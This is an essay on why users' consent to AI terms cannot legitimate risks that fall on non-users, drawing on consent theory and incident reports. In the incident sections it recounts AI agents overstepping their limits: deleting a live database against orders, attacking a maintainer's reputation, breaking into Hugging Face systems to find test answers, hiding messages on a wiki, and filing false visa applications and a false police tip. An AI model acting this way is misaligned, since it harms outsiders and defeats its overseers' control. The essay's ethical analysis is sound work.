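# Why informed consent fails for AI risks that fall on non-users

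## What consent does, and what legitimacy means

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding what they are agreeing to. A patient who signs a consent form before an operation accepts the risk of infection, a bad reaction to the anaesthetic, or even death, and the surgeon may then go ahead. Suppose the surgeon's equipment could also explode and hurt a neighbour on the other side of the wall. The neighbour gains nothing from the operation and was never asked to accept the danger, however carefully the surgeon explained it to the patient.

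Artificial intelligence (AI) puts many people in the neighbour's position. AI companies offer their systems to anyone who accepts the terms, but some of the gravest risks of the most capable systems, such as help with making weapons or breaking into computer networks, fall on people who never accepted any terms. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) distinguishes three roles a person can have in a risk: facing it, benefiting from it and deciding on it. The patient has all three roles, while the neighbour only faces the risk. Unlike the neighbour, people who never use AI may benefit from it, for instance through a new drug, but they too have no part in the decision.

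### The conditions of informed consent

Hippocratic writings advised physicians to conceal most things from their patients, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Abuses in research did much to shape the modern rule that consent is required. *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trials of physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. Its first article makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject have the legal capacity to consent, choose free of force, fraud and duress, and know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. The phrase "informed consent" reached American courts in 1957, in the case of Salgo, a patient whose legs were permanently paralysed after a procedure on his aorta. His doctors had not told him of the risk. The *Belmont Report* (1979), written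 by a US national commission on research with human subjects, divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and grounded it in respect for persons.

Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, reports that bioethicists now commonly list five conditions for informed consent: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness, capacity, and the giving of consent itself. The last condition matters for AI because people can be informed without anyone asking for their consent.

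Whoever seeks consent is responsible for disclosure. A surgeon must explain the operation, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Dougherty imagines a physician who removes a patient's prostate without mentioning that the operation causes sterility. The patient signed, but the physician cannot use the signature as a defence, having obtained it by withholding that fact. Capacity and voluntariness can fail in much the same way. A sedative that dulls a patient's worry about risk can invalidate the consent that follows, and so can an officer's threat to imprison an innocent person who refuses to join a study.

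How much a person must understand in order to consent is disputed. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require only that the person know that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. One of their test cases is a lung-cancer patient who agrees to an experimental vaccine after a careful explanation of its risks, and a week later is sure that there are none. Dougherty requires more, including an understanding of the risks and the alternatives. This disagreement matters to anyone who has clicked "I agree" beneath a page of terms, but not to the neighbour, who was never asked to agree.

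### Consent as a waiver

Consent works by removing an objection. Competent adults have rights over their own bodies and property, and other people have matching duties not to interfere. Millum and Bromwich define valid consent to some treatment as an act by which a person waives their own right against that treatment. Dougherty describes the same event as releasing somebody from a duty. Surgery, for example, would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it.

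Consent changes only what the two parties owe each other, and only for the act in question. Millum and Bromwich point out that a patient who lets a doctor draw blood has not let anyone else stick a needle in their arm, and has not let the doctor hug them. Dougherty calls the area over which a person has the authority to consent their "personal domain", which includes their person and their property. The patient's consent does not change what the doctor owes to the next patient or to the people next door.

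Consent to a risk also doesn't settle whether the risk is wise to take. The sixth article of *The Nuremberg Code* says the degree of risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. The fifth rules out experiments that give reason in advance to expect death or disabling injury, except "perhaps" where the physicians also serve as subjects. These limits apply even when the subject consents. The *Belmont Report* also separates consent from the weighing of risks and benefits. It derives consent mainly from respect for persons, and the weighing from beneficence, the duty to avoid harm and do good. The weighing includes risks to the subject's family and to society at large.

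Medical ethics can often leave out third parties because many treatments endanger only the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account explicitly sets them aside. Its central rule is that a substantial intervention on a capable adult who has not validly consented is impermissible, "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". This exception limits a patient's power to refuse, as when health authorities forcibly isolate people during an epidemic. It does not address how a patient's consent can affect other people, which is the issue with AI. The *Belmont Report* includes a similar exception, saying that respect for autonomy means leaving people's actions unobstructed unless they are "clearly detrimental to others".

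### Developers, users and non-users

In this report, a developer is a company that trains an AI model and decides whether to release it. A user is a person or organisation that has agreed to the developer's terms and uses its system. A non-user is a person who faces a risk from the system that they neither agreed to nor created by using it. The same person can be a user with respect to one risk and a non-user with respect to another. Someone who consults a model every day has not agreed to anything about what a stranger does with it, so they are a non-user with respect to the risks of the stranger's use.

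A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could help cause severe harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a weapon or by finding exploitable flaws in a hospital's computers. How much it matters depends on uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from the model. A crude measure of uplift is *q* − *p*, where *p* is the person's chance of carrying out an attack without the model and *q* is their chance with it. A model that repeats information found in any library may provide hardly any uplift, while one that corrects the mistake in a beginner's procedure may provide a lot, even if it reveals no secret.

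Developers tell users about their systems mainly through terms of service and safety reports. The terms of service are the contract a user accepts on signing up. They typically list forbidden uses, warn that the system's answers can be wrong, and limit the developer's liability. Developers also enforce some of these terms through the product. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, observes that models refuse requests that violate the terms, leaving users no recourse, and that companies thereby use the model to govern its users. Developers publish safety reports, often called system cards or model cards, alongside major releases. These reports commonly describe tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards the developer has added, and the developer's judgement of the remaining risk.

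Such disclosure can fall short of informed consent even for users. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) examine software that helps to decide on loans, bail or school places. They find that people often cannot understand these automated decision systems well enough to consent to them, and often have no reasonable way to avoid them. They conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes uses. The point about avoidance is open to challenge. A very sick person may have no decent alternative to an unpleasant life-saving drug, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats it as plainly mistaken to infer that giving them the drug is wrong.

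A developer could fix many of these faults with plainer terms and fuller reports. Even if every user then understood everything, non-users would still not have consented. They could read a published safety report and be just as well informed as users, but the developer never asked for their consent.

### Benefit, permissibility and legitimacy

Arguments about releasing a risky model often mix up three questions. The question of benefit is whether the risk is worth taking, given what the model may do for medicine or the economy. The question of permissibility is whether the developer may impose the risk on these particular people, given how large it is, what precautions are taken and what they get in return. The question of legitimacy, which is the main subject here, is who has the standing to make a decision that endangers others.

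The neighbour's case shows how they differ. Suppose the surgeon's equipment saves a hundred lives a year and has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding. Most people would call that worth the risk. They might still think it impermissible to put the machine against a bedroom wall when an empty basement was free. Someone satisfied on both counts could still object to the surgeon deciding alone, because fire safety in a shared building is for the residents or the city's inspectors to decide.

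Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who is bad with money. You may invest better than the friend does, care about their welfare and follow impeccable procedures, but none of this entitles you to run their finances. The example is persuasive, though partly because the money plainly belongs to the friend. No single person owns the decision whether to release a model that could endanger millions. The example therefore shows that good judgement does not confer authority, but it doesn't show who has the authority to make that decision.

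Lazar gives a collective example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps were meant to find contacts whom infected people had forgotten, but they could work properly on iPhones and Android phones only through a protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The firms chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but prevented the apps from supplementing manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that the health authorities of democratic states should have weighed privacy against public health, and he leaves aside whether the firms did so correctly.

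Lazar argues that one party has power over another when it can significantly affect their interests, options or beliefs, and that the extent of this power depends partly on the risks it exposes them to. His examples are mostly search engines, social media and chatbots. But if exposing people to risk counts, a developer that releases a model with a dangerous capability exercises power over non-users even if no attack follows.

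Writers on the subject use "legitimacy" differently. Lazar asks what power is for, how its holders use it and who they are. He calls the "how" "procedural legitimacy" and the "who" "proper authority". Stone and Mittelstadt adopt his division but use "legitimacy" for the "who", as this section does. They also define legitimacy as what makes power morally permissible, which risks merging two of the three questions. Their own example shows that the two are separate. The apartheid regime in South Africa had no right to rule, but it was still permissible for it to enforce the law against murder. Conversely, an elected council can have the right to decide and still approve a foolish risk.

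Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call an institution legitimate to the extent that the public believes it is. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes this approach and criticises private companies for setting norms for speech and access, often outside the channels that the public recognises as conferring authority. Public recognition matters in practice because people may refuse to cooperate with an institution they do not accept. But the public can be mistaken. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. A poll showing wide trust in AI developers would therefore not establish their right to impose risks.

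Developers can reply, with some justification, that they are lawful businesses selling a lawful product and that the legislature has already given them whatever authority they need. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a company which hires and fires under existing law needs no further authority, but they hold that a new relation of power needs its own legitimation, whether the parties or the kind of power is new. The strength of the developers' reply therefore depends largely on whether releasing a model with dangerous capabilities is ordinary commerce or a new power over strangers.

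Non-users' lack of consent does not by itself make it illegitimate to impose a risk on them. Changes to traffic rules can alter accident rates on a large scale, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, people do not think these changes require each citizen's consent. But in a democracy, the officials who change the rules are accountable to the people on the roads, whereas an AI developer's directors need not be accountable to non-users.

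## Which AI risks fall on users and which on other people

AI developers create a more mixed set of risks than officials who change a traffic rule, who know roughly whom they are endangering: the people on the roads. Users' consent matters more for some AI risks than for others, depending mainly on who suffers the harm and whose action triggers it. If the same user triggers the harm and suffers it, that user's consent may count for something. In several of the most serious incidents of 2026, the victim and the user were different parties, and in some there was no user.

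### Harm to the user

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut table salt out of his diet consulted ChatGPT and then replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he went to hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromide poisoning and stayed for three weeks. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, who described the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they put a similar question to an older version, its answer mentioned bromide but included no specific health warning.

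Like a surgical patient, this man faced the risk, hoped to benefit and made the decision himself. He may not have understood the danger well enough to consent to it, but a clearer warning might have helped him understand it.

Dependence is a harder case because it develops gradually. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was over a million people. Signs of attachment are not yet harm, and the estimate is the company's own. But someone who can no longer easily stop using a product isn't freely consenting to keep using it, whatever they understood when they signed up.

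These risks can also burden other people, such as a relative who has to care for the patient. Still, a user's informed consent makes the most sense for risks of this kind.

### Malicious users and their victims

Criminals accept an AI company's terms when they open an account, then break them in ways that mostly harm other people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers who used the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. It also compromised companies that run hotel wifi, and through them reached guests who had gone online. A separate group of criminals stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and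 got into airline systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers.

The hackers are clearly to blame for these thefts, though the developer may also be partly to blame. The passengers had not agreed to anything that would cover the thefts.

Some attackers had no agreement with the developer either. One stole an access key from a victim and used it for roughly three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. The terms of service bound the key's owner, who had done nothing wrong, but not the thief.

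It is difficult to say how much Claude added to all this. Anthropic measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This measure is broader than *q* − *p*, the difference in one attacker's chance of success, because it also covers a hacker who would have robbed one company anyway but may now rob forty. The company's investigators judge that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. They had good evidence of what the attackers did with Claude, but no comparison group of similar hackers working without it. They also chose the most notable cases, which can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is. None of the hacking involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models.

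### How large is the risk from biological weapons?

A biological attack could kill people in countries where nobody had used the model that helped the attacker. Researchers want to assess this risk before anyone is harmed, so they test whether models help people with laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the AI models of mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The main measure was completion of a core set of biology tasks, which four people (5.2%) achieved in the AI group and five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a pooled estimate suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95%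 interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling.

On the main measure, *q* − *p* was slightly below zero. But the trial had too few successes in either group to rule out an uplift of several percentage points, and even a small uplift can matter when many people have access to a model. If *n* people attempt an attack and the model raises each one's chance of success by *q* − *p*, it adds *n*(*q* − *p*) successful attacks on average. For illustration, 100 attempts with an uplift of one percentage point would produce one extra successful attack on average. A trial of 153 people has almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

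The trial also tested novices, not trained biologists, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025. For newer models, the public must rely largely on the developers' own ratings. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published in September, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

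Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons, so a rating of "not crossed" is less reassuring than it sounds. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such people significant uplift, but holds that the models do not meet the new threshold. That acknowledgement might have been enough to cross the old one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight of Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but according to The Next Web it had not asked for one.

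This evidence does not support a reliable numerical estimate of the risk. Models from mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in finishing the work. However, a leading developer does not rule out that its newer models significantly help people who are more dangerous than novices, and the non-users who would be harmed as a result have no say in setting the threshold.

### Agents acting for well-meaning users

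An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing websites, writing code or sending messages. A user can cause harm through an agent without intending to. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who had chosen to use the agent, although he had told it to change nothing.

An AI agent can harm someone who never agreed to use it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent then published a blog post attacking his character and motives, as Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having told it to write the post, and if that is true, no human decided to attack him.

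The operator's consent doesn't help Shambaugh, because the operator had no right to put his reputation at risk. Shambaugh had refused the only thing the agent asked of him. Fuller disclosure might have prevented the post by prompting the operator to supervise the agent more closely. Disclosure would then have served as a precaution, much as a warning label on a chainsaw protects bystanders without asking for their consent.

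### Models under test

A model can also harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. During the tests, models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model meant only for internal use. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

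OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems, reached some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI adds that they copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it advised its own users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

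Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only one. The agents took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that, according to Modal's chief technology officer, the incident had not compromised Modal's own platform. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI (2026) said it would notify the owners. The agents got into OpenAI's own systems too, where they read 956 stored secrets.

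Hugging Face learned of the intrusion from its own monitoring. It informed law enforcement and then published its notice on July 16, when it did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19. The company linked the intrusion to its models on July 20, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on July 21. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI had noticed only after somebody notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). An earlier sign came on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

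Hugging Face was itself a user of commercial AI models. It tried to analyse the attack with some of them, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it used a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Any terms it had accepted for commercial products could hardly have covered an experiment inside OpenAI. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models for security work. This may be a decent form of repair, but it cannot count as consent because Hugging Face had no chance to refuse beforehand.

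The agents broke in to look for answers to their test, but OpenAI found that the intrusion did not improve their scores. Testing is easier to defend, since non-users are safer if a developer knows what a model can do before releasing it. But the incident extends the question of legitimacy beyond the decision to release a model, because training and testing may already have harmed some outsiders by the time a developer makes that decision.

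Anthropic searched its own records after the Hugging Face incident and found similar cases. On July 27 it notified three organisations whose systems its models had entered during tests. The two it managed to reach had not noticed. SecurityWeek reported that a fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August in a batch of records the first search had missed. Victims cannot object to an intrusion they don't know about, and they depend on the developer to look for it and tell them.

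Developers have not always told people promptly what their AI agents have done. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board and that the company did not disclose this for weeks. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported that the agents used more than ten other websites, though this use did not amount to hacking.

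On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also visited US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and OpenAI found no sign that they had reached anything confidential. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes a more worrying report from the research lab Transluce that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. Transluce also found other unauthorised activity on federal and state sites, some of which it could not clearly trace to OpenAI. Non-users who can't tell whose agent harmed them don't know whom to complain to.

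Anthropic disclosed in October that its model had made false statements to officials, though it had not hacked any government systems. On October 8 the company told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. A false tip can waste detectives' time, and it could do far more harm to anyone it implicates. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, and the department learned of the first application about five months after it was submitted. The White House responded by telling all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately, but it did not make clear what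 would happen to a company that failed to do so.

These events vary widely in seriousness. Reading public statistics harms nobody, while the break-in at Hugging Face would be serious if a person had done it. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the break-in, but the law is still unsettled on who must pay for harm caused by such models, as Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

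### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism (2026), describing Binance's own investigation, reported that the attackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that hijacking the tool was the only new step and that the attackers needed no AI for the others.

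The theft reversed the usual roles in malicious use, because outsiders took over a tool that Binance was using and turned it against the company. Binance had chosen to run the tool and expected to gain from it, so it is more like the patient than the neighbour. Insofar as Binance lost its own money, it was harmed by a risk it had taken, and its consent has some force, provided it understood that outsiders might use the tool against it.

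Binance's customers are harder to classify as users or as other people. They had agreed to let the company hold their assets, but they did not choose its AI tools, and many would not have known about them. It seems fair to say that they left ordinary security decisions to Binance, as people who rent a safe-deposit box leave the choice of locks to the bank. This is less convincing for a new kind of tool whose weaknesses the company may not have understood.

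The theft may also harm people who have no account or agreement with Binance. United Nations experts have reported that North Korea uses stolen cryptocurrency to fund its weapons programmes, which threaten people whether or not they use the exchange.

The size of the loss is a poor measure of how much AI contributed to it. If the hackers could have found another way in, the hijacked tool helped them only a little, even though they took billions. Segal's account suggests that they might have found one, but it does not establish what would have happened without the tool.

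### Risks that users and non-users share

Hugging Face used commercial models and was still a non-user with respect to OpenAI's tests. Some of the most serious risks put everyone in that position. An engineered epidemic would threaten people whether or not they had an account, and a cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity would affect every home in it. A user who agrees to a warning about wrong answers has accepted, at most, the risk of being misled. That agreement does not cover an epidemic that a stranger might start, so the fact that more than a billion people now use AI does not show that a large part of the public has accepted these dangers.

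A patient's consent matters largely because refusing an operation avoids its dangers. Users also lack that option when a risk extends to non-users. Someone who closes their account because they fear AI could help cause an epidemic loses the service and remains just as exposed.

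## The argument that a user's consent cannot cover harm to others

If closing an account leaves a person just as exposed to an epidemic, then opening the account cannot have settled whether they should be exposed. The argument behind this thought has four premises:

1. Imposing a serious risk on someone requires either that person's waiver or some other justification.
2. A person can waive only their own claims.
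3. For many dangerous capabilities, most of the people at risk are not users.
4. Disclosure can inform a choice, but it does not give anyone a choice they lacked.

Users' consent, however well informed, therefore cannot legitimate risks to non-users. If everyone at risk had waived their claim against being exposed, the developer would be entitled to go ahead, because each person would have decided about their own exposure. Without those waivers, the developer's entitlement must have some other basis. The argument leaves open whether there is one, so it does not prove that releasing models that carry these risks is wrong.

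Only the premise about who is at risk is empirical. The others are claims about ethics and about how consent works.

### Why a serious risk needs a justification

Someone who drives recklessly through a town and hits nobody may have done no harm, but Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) note in *Ethical Risk for AI* that the driving may still be wrong. If so, non-users can ask what entitles a developer to endanger them before any attack happens.

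Not every risk needs consent. Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* that drivers impose a tiny risk of death on each pedestrian they pass, and that pedestrians have no right to be asked first. Steel then imagines a choice between driving, which slightly endangers a pedestrian, and staying at home, where the floor might collapse onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour each had a veto and both used it, neither option would be permissible. The premise avoids this problem by allowing for justifications other than consent.

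Philosophers have not agreed on what justifies putting people at risk without their consent. According to *Does benefit justify research with children?*, they have written a great deal about harming people and much less about imposing a risk of harm. The problem comes up in cases ranging from medical research on children to the storage of radioactive waste.

A risk can be serious across a population even when it is very small for each non-user. Suppose a model raises everyone's chance of dying this year by one in a million. Most people would hardly notice such a risk, but in a country of 300 million it amounts to 300 expected deaths that year. The small risk to each person may make imposing it easier to justify, but it would be odd if a decision expected to cause 300 deaths needed no justification at all.

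### Why consent does not reach other people

Hyams (2011) writes in *When Consent Doesn't Work* that a person who consents may waive a right, as a patient does, or give up a freedom, which gives someone else a right. Users who accept a developer's terms may do both. For example, they might give up a claim to compensation for bad advice and the freedom to use the model for hacking. Users give up only what is their own in each case, so their consent doesn't change a stranger's claim against being hacked.

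Parents can consent for young children, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions proxies who decide for patients who cannot. Parents and proxies can do this because they have authority over a particular person's affairs. Someone who signs up for help with their emails has no such authority over the rest of the population. Adding more users does not change this, since each user can waive only their own claims.

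Medical researchers face the same problem when they deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease. The volunteers are told of the dangers and may refuse, but they could infect people outside the study. Steel reports that US rules neither cap the risk to these bystanders nor require their consent. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* adds that the federal regulations mention a duty to minimise risks only for research subjects, and that some writers have therefore doubted whether researchers should address risks to third parties at all.

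Nobody, however, fills this gap in the rules by arguing that the volunteers have consented for everyone else. A report on proposed Zika infection studies, which Steel quotes, concluded that risks to bystanders are reasonable only if researchers can bring them close to zero. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes how they might do so by following strict biosafety procedures and isolating volunteers while they are contagious. It also records a proposal to ask the people at risk, or their communities, for consent before the study starts. All of these measures are based on the assumption that bystanders still have a claim after the volunteer has consented.

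A developer with millions of users cannot protect others as thoroughly as a research centre can by keeping a few dozen volunteers indoors until the danger has passed. The developer can, however, restrict access to a model's riskiest abilities.

### Who is at risk

Suppose that 10 million people in a country of 300 million use an AI model, and that one of them uses it to start an epidemic that kills 30,000 people at random. Users make up one-thirtieth of the population, so on average 1,000 of the dead would be users and 29,000, or about 97%, would be non-users who had never accepted the model's terms.

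Some criminals choose their victims, and they may prefer people with money or with jobs at technology companies, who may be more likely than others to use AI. But even if each user were ten times as likely as each non-user to become a victim, about 74% of the harm would still fall on non-users.

Records of past incidents also suggest that much of the harm from AI falls on people other than users. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, and 43% of them involved malicious actors or misuse. It also cites earlier research which found that AI incidents often harm third parties, groups or society at large. But the databases depend on what journalists choose to cover, so these figures are a poor guide to how common each kind of harm is.

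Some people are neither clearly users nor clearly bystanders. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) sorted 962 incidents by who was harmed. Besides users, their categories include the public, who are harmed in parts of ordinary life they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street or visiting a hospital. A third category, "participants", includes job applicants whom an employer screens with AI. An applicant has to deal with the system to apply for the job, and has usually agreed to nothing with its developer. For the purposes of this argument, the applicant is a non-user.

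Experts' opinions offer weaker support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated seven groups by their vulnerability to AI risks. They judged the most vulnerable groups to be users and members of the public whom AI affects whether or not they use it. They mostly rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. The survey suggests that the companies making the decisions are less exposed than the people affected by them, but it doesn't show that non-users are more vulnerable than users.

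Few past incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they provide only limited evidence about dangerous capabilities. A better reason to accept the premise is that viruses and power cuts spread beyond a developer's users. The premise covers "many" dangerous capabilities rather than all of them because there are exceptions, such as some attacks that turn a company's own AI tools against it.

### What disclosure leaves unchanged

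Reading a safety report gives non-users no say in whether they are exposed to the danger, but a developer might take their silence as agreement. Hyams accepts that people can consent by saying nothing, as when a chairperson asks a meeting for objections to a proposal and nobody speaks up. But those present know that their silence will count as consent, and an objection would normally at least delay the proposal. A developer that publishes a safety report has not asked its readers whether they object or promised to stop if they do.

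Disclosure sometimes opens up new options. A hospital that learns of a flaw in its software can repair it before an attacker finds it. The hospital can then choose how to deal with the danger, at its own expense, but not whether the developer may create it. If the hospital does nothing, it may be careless, but it has not consented to an attack, just as a person who leaves a window open has not consented to a burglary.

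### What refusing the product changes

The count of users and non-users leaves something out. The 1,000 users who die in the invented epidemic are also victims of what somebody else did with the model. It is therefore more accurate to divide each person's risk according to whose use it comes from:

*r* = *a* + *b*

Here *r* is the person's total risk from the model, *a* is the part from their own use, and *b* is the part from everyone else's.

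Suppose each user has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of carrying out the attack. With 10 million users, an attack happens about once a century on average, and each attack kills one person in 10,000. Everyone then has a one-in-a-million risk per year of dying because of other people's use. Suppose users also run a risk of two in a million from their own use, perhaps from following bad medical advice.

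| Person | Own use (*a*) | Other people's use (*b*) | Total yearly risk of death, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| A user who quits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Someone who never used the model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Anyone, if all 300 million people use it | 2 | 30 | 32 |

A user who quits reduces *a* to zero but does not change *b*. This suggests that a user's consent can cover a risk only if refusing the product would have avoided it. Agreeing to the terms may therefore count as accepting the risk of bad medical advice, but not the risk of the epidemic, which the user would have faced anyway.

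A mass boycott could lower *b*, since a model with fewer users has fewer potential attackers. But no single person can achieve this by refusing to use the model, and each person can consent or refuse only for themselves.

### If nearly everyone is a user

AI is widely used, but a large part of humanity has still not accepted any AI company's terms. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users by late September, or about one in seven people in the world. These figures leave out people who use only other companies' AI.

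The objection would fail even if everyone used AI. In the last row of the table everyone is a user, so no non-users remain in the ordinary sense. Yet each person's risk from other people's use is thirty times as high, because there are thirty times as many potential attackers, and it now makes up about 94% of the total. The calculation assumes that new users are as likely to attack as the old ones. If the people most inclined to attack signed up early, *b* would rise by less, but it would not fall.

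A developer could add a clause in which users accept the risk of one another's misuse. Users would be waiving their own claims, so the clause might have some force against a user who complained later. But a person who rejected the clause would face the same risk as one who accepted it, so accepting it would be more like giving up the right to complain in return for a service than like permitting the risk. Young children could not validly accept the clause, and an epidemic caused by misuse would threaten them too.

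### Whether use shows public acceptance

Some people argue that because AI is popular and nobody forces the public to use chatbots, the public must accept what AI companies are doing.

Some users know too little about AI for their use to count as informed consent, and others use it only because they fear falling behind at work. These points are a common reply to the appeal to users' consent, but they are a weak basis for a general answer. Hyams explains that philosophers disagree about how poor a person's alternatives must be before their consent fails. Hyams also observes that people tend to regard consent as ineffective when someone has deliberately withheld information, but not when the person's ignorance is their own fault. A user who ignored a clear warning may well have consented to the risk it described.

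A better reply is that even if users consent freely, their consent does not cover everything the company does. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals has shown that they find it useful for that. They have expressed no view on whether the company should train a model that could help design a virus, just as a driver who buys petrol has expressed none on how an oil company should run its offshore rigs.

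People can also use a product while wishing it did not exist. Quitting would not protect users of a model from other people's use of it, so they may sensibly keep using it and still vote to ban it. Their use shows that they prefer having the service when the danger exists either way, but not whether they would accept the danger if they had a say.

David Hume made a similar point against John Locke, who had argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Hume compared a poor peasant, who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages, to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea, so staying aboard is not evidence that he consents. Non-users arguably have even less choice than Hume's passenger, because they cannot escape the risks of AI at all. Users benefit from AI, as a passenger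 might eat the ship's food, but accepting that benefit does not amount to consenting to the risks.

### Whether sharing the benefits amounts to consent

Some non-users will gain more from AI than they risk, but gaining from it does not mean they agreed to it. If a neighbour takes your car without asking and returns it with a full tank, you may be better off even though you never agreed to lend it.

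Douglas and colleagues build on Hansson's three roles. They argue that people who cannot decide on a risk depend on those who can, and that this dependence exposes them to domination, in which someone else's decisions can harm them without their having a say. In one of their examples, a pedestrian may benefit if self-driving taxis make the roads safer, but has no say in how cautiously the taxis drive.

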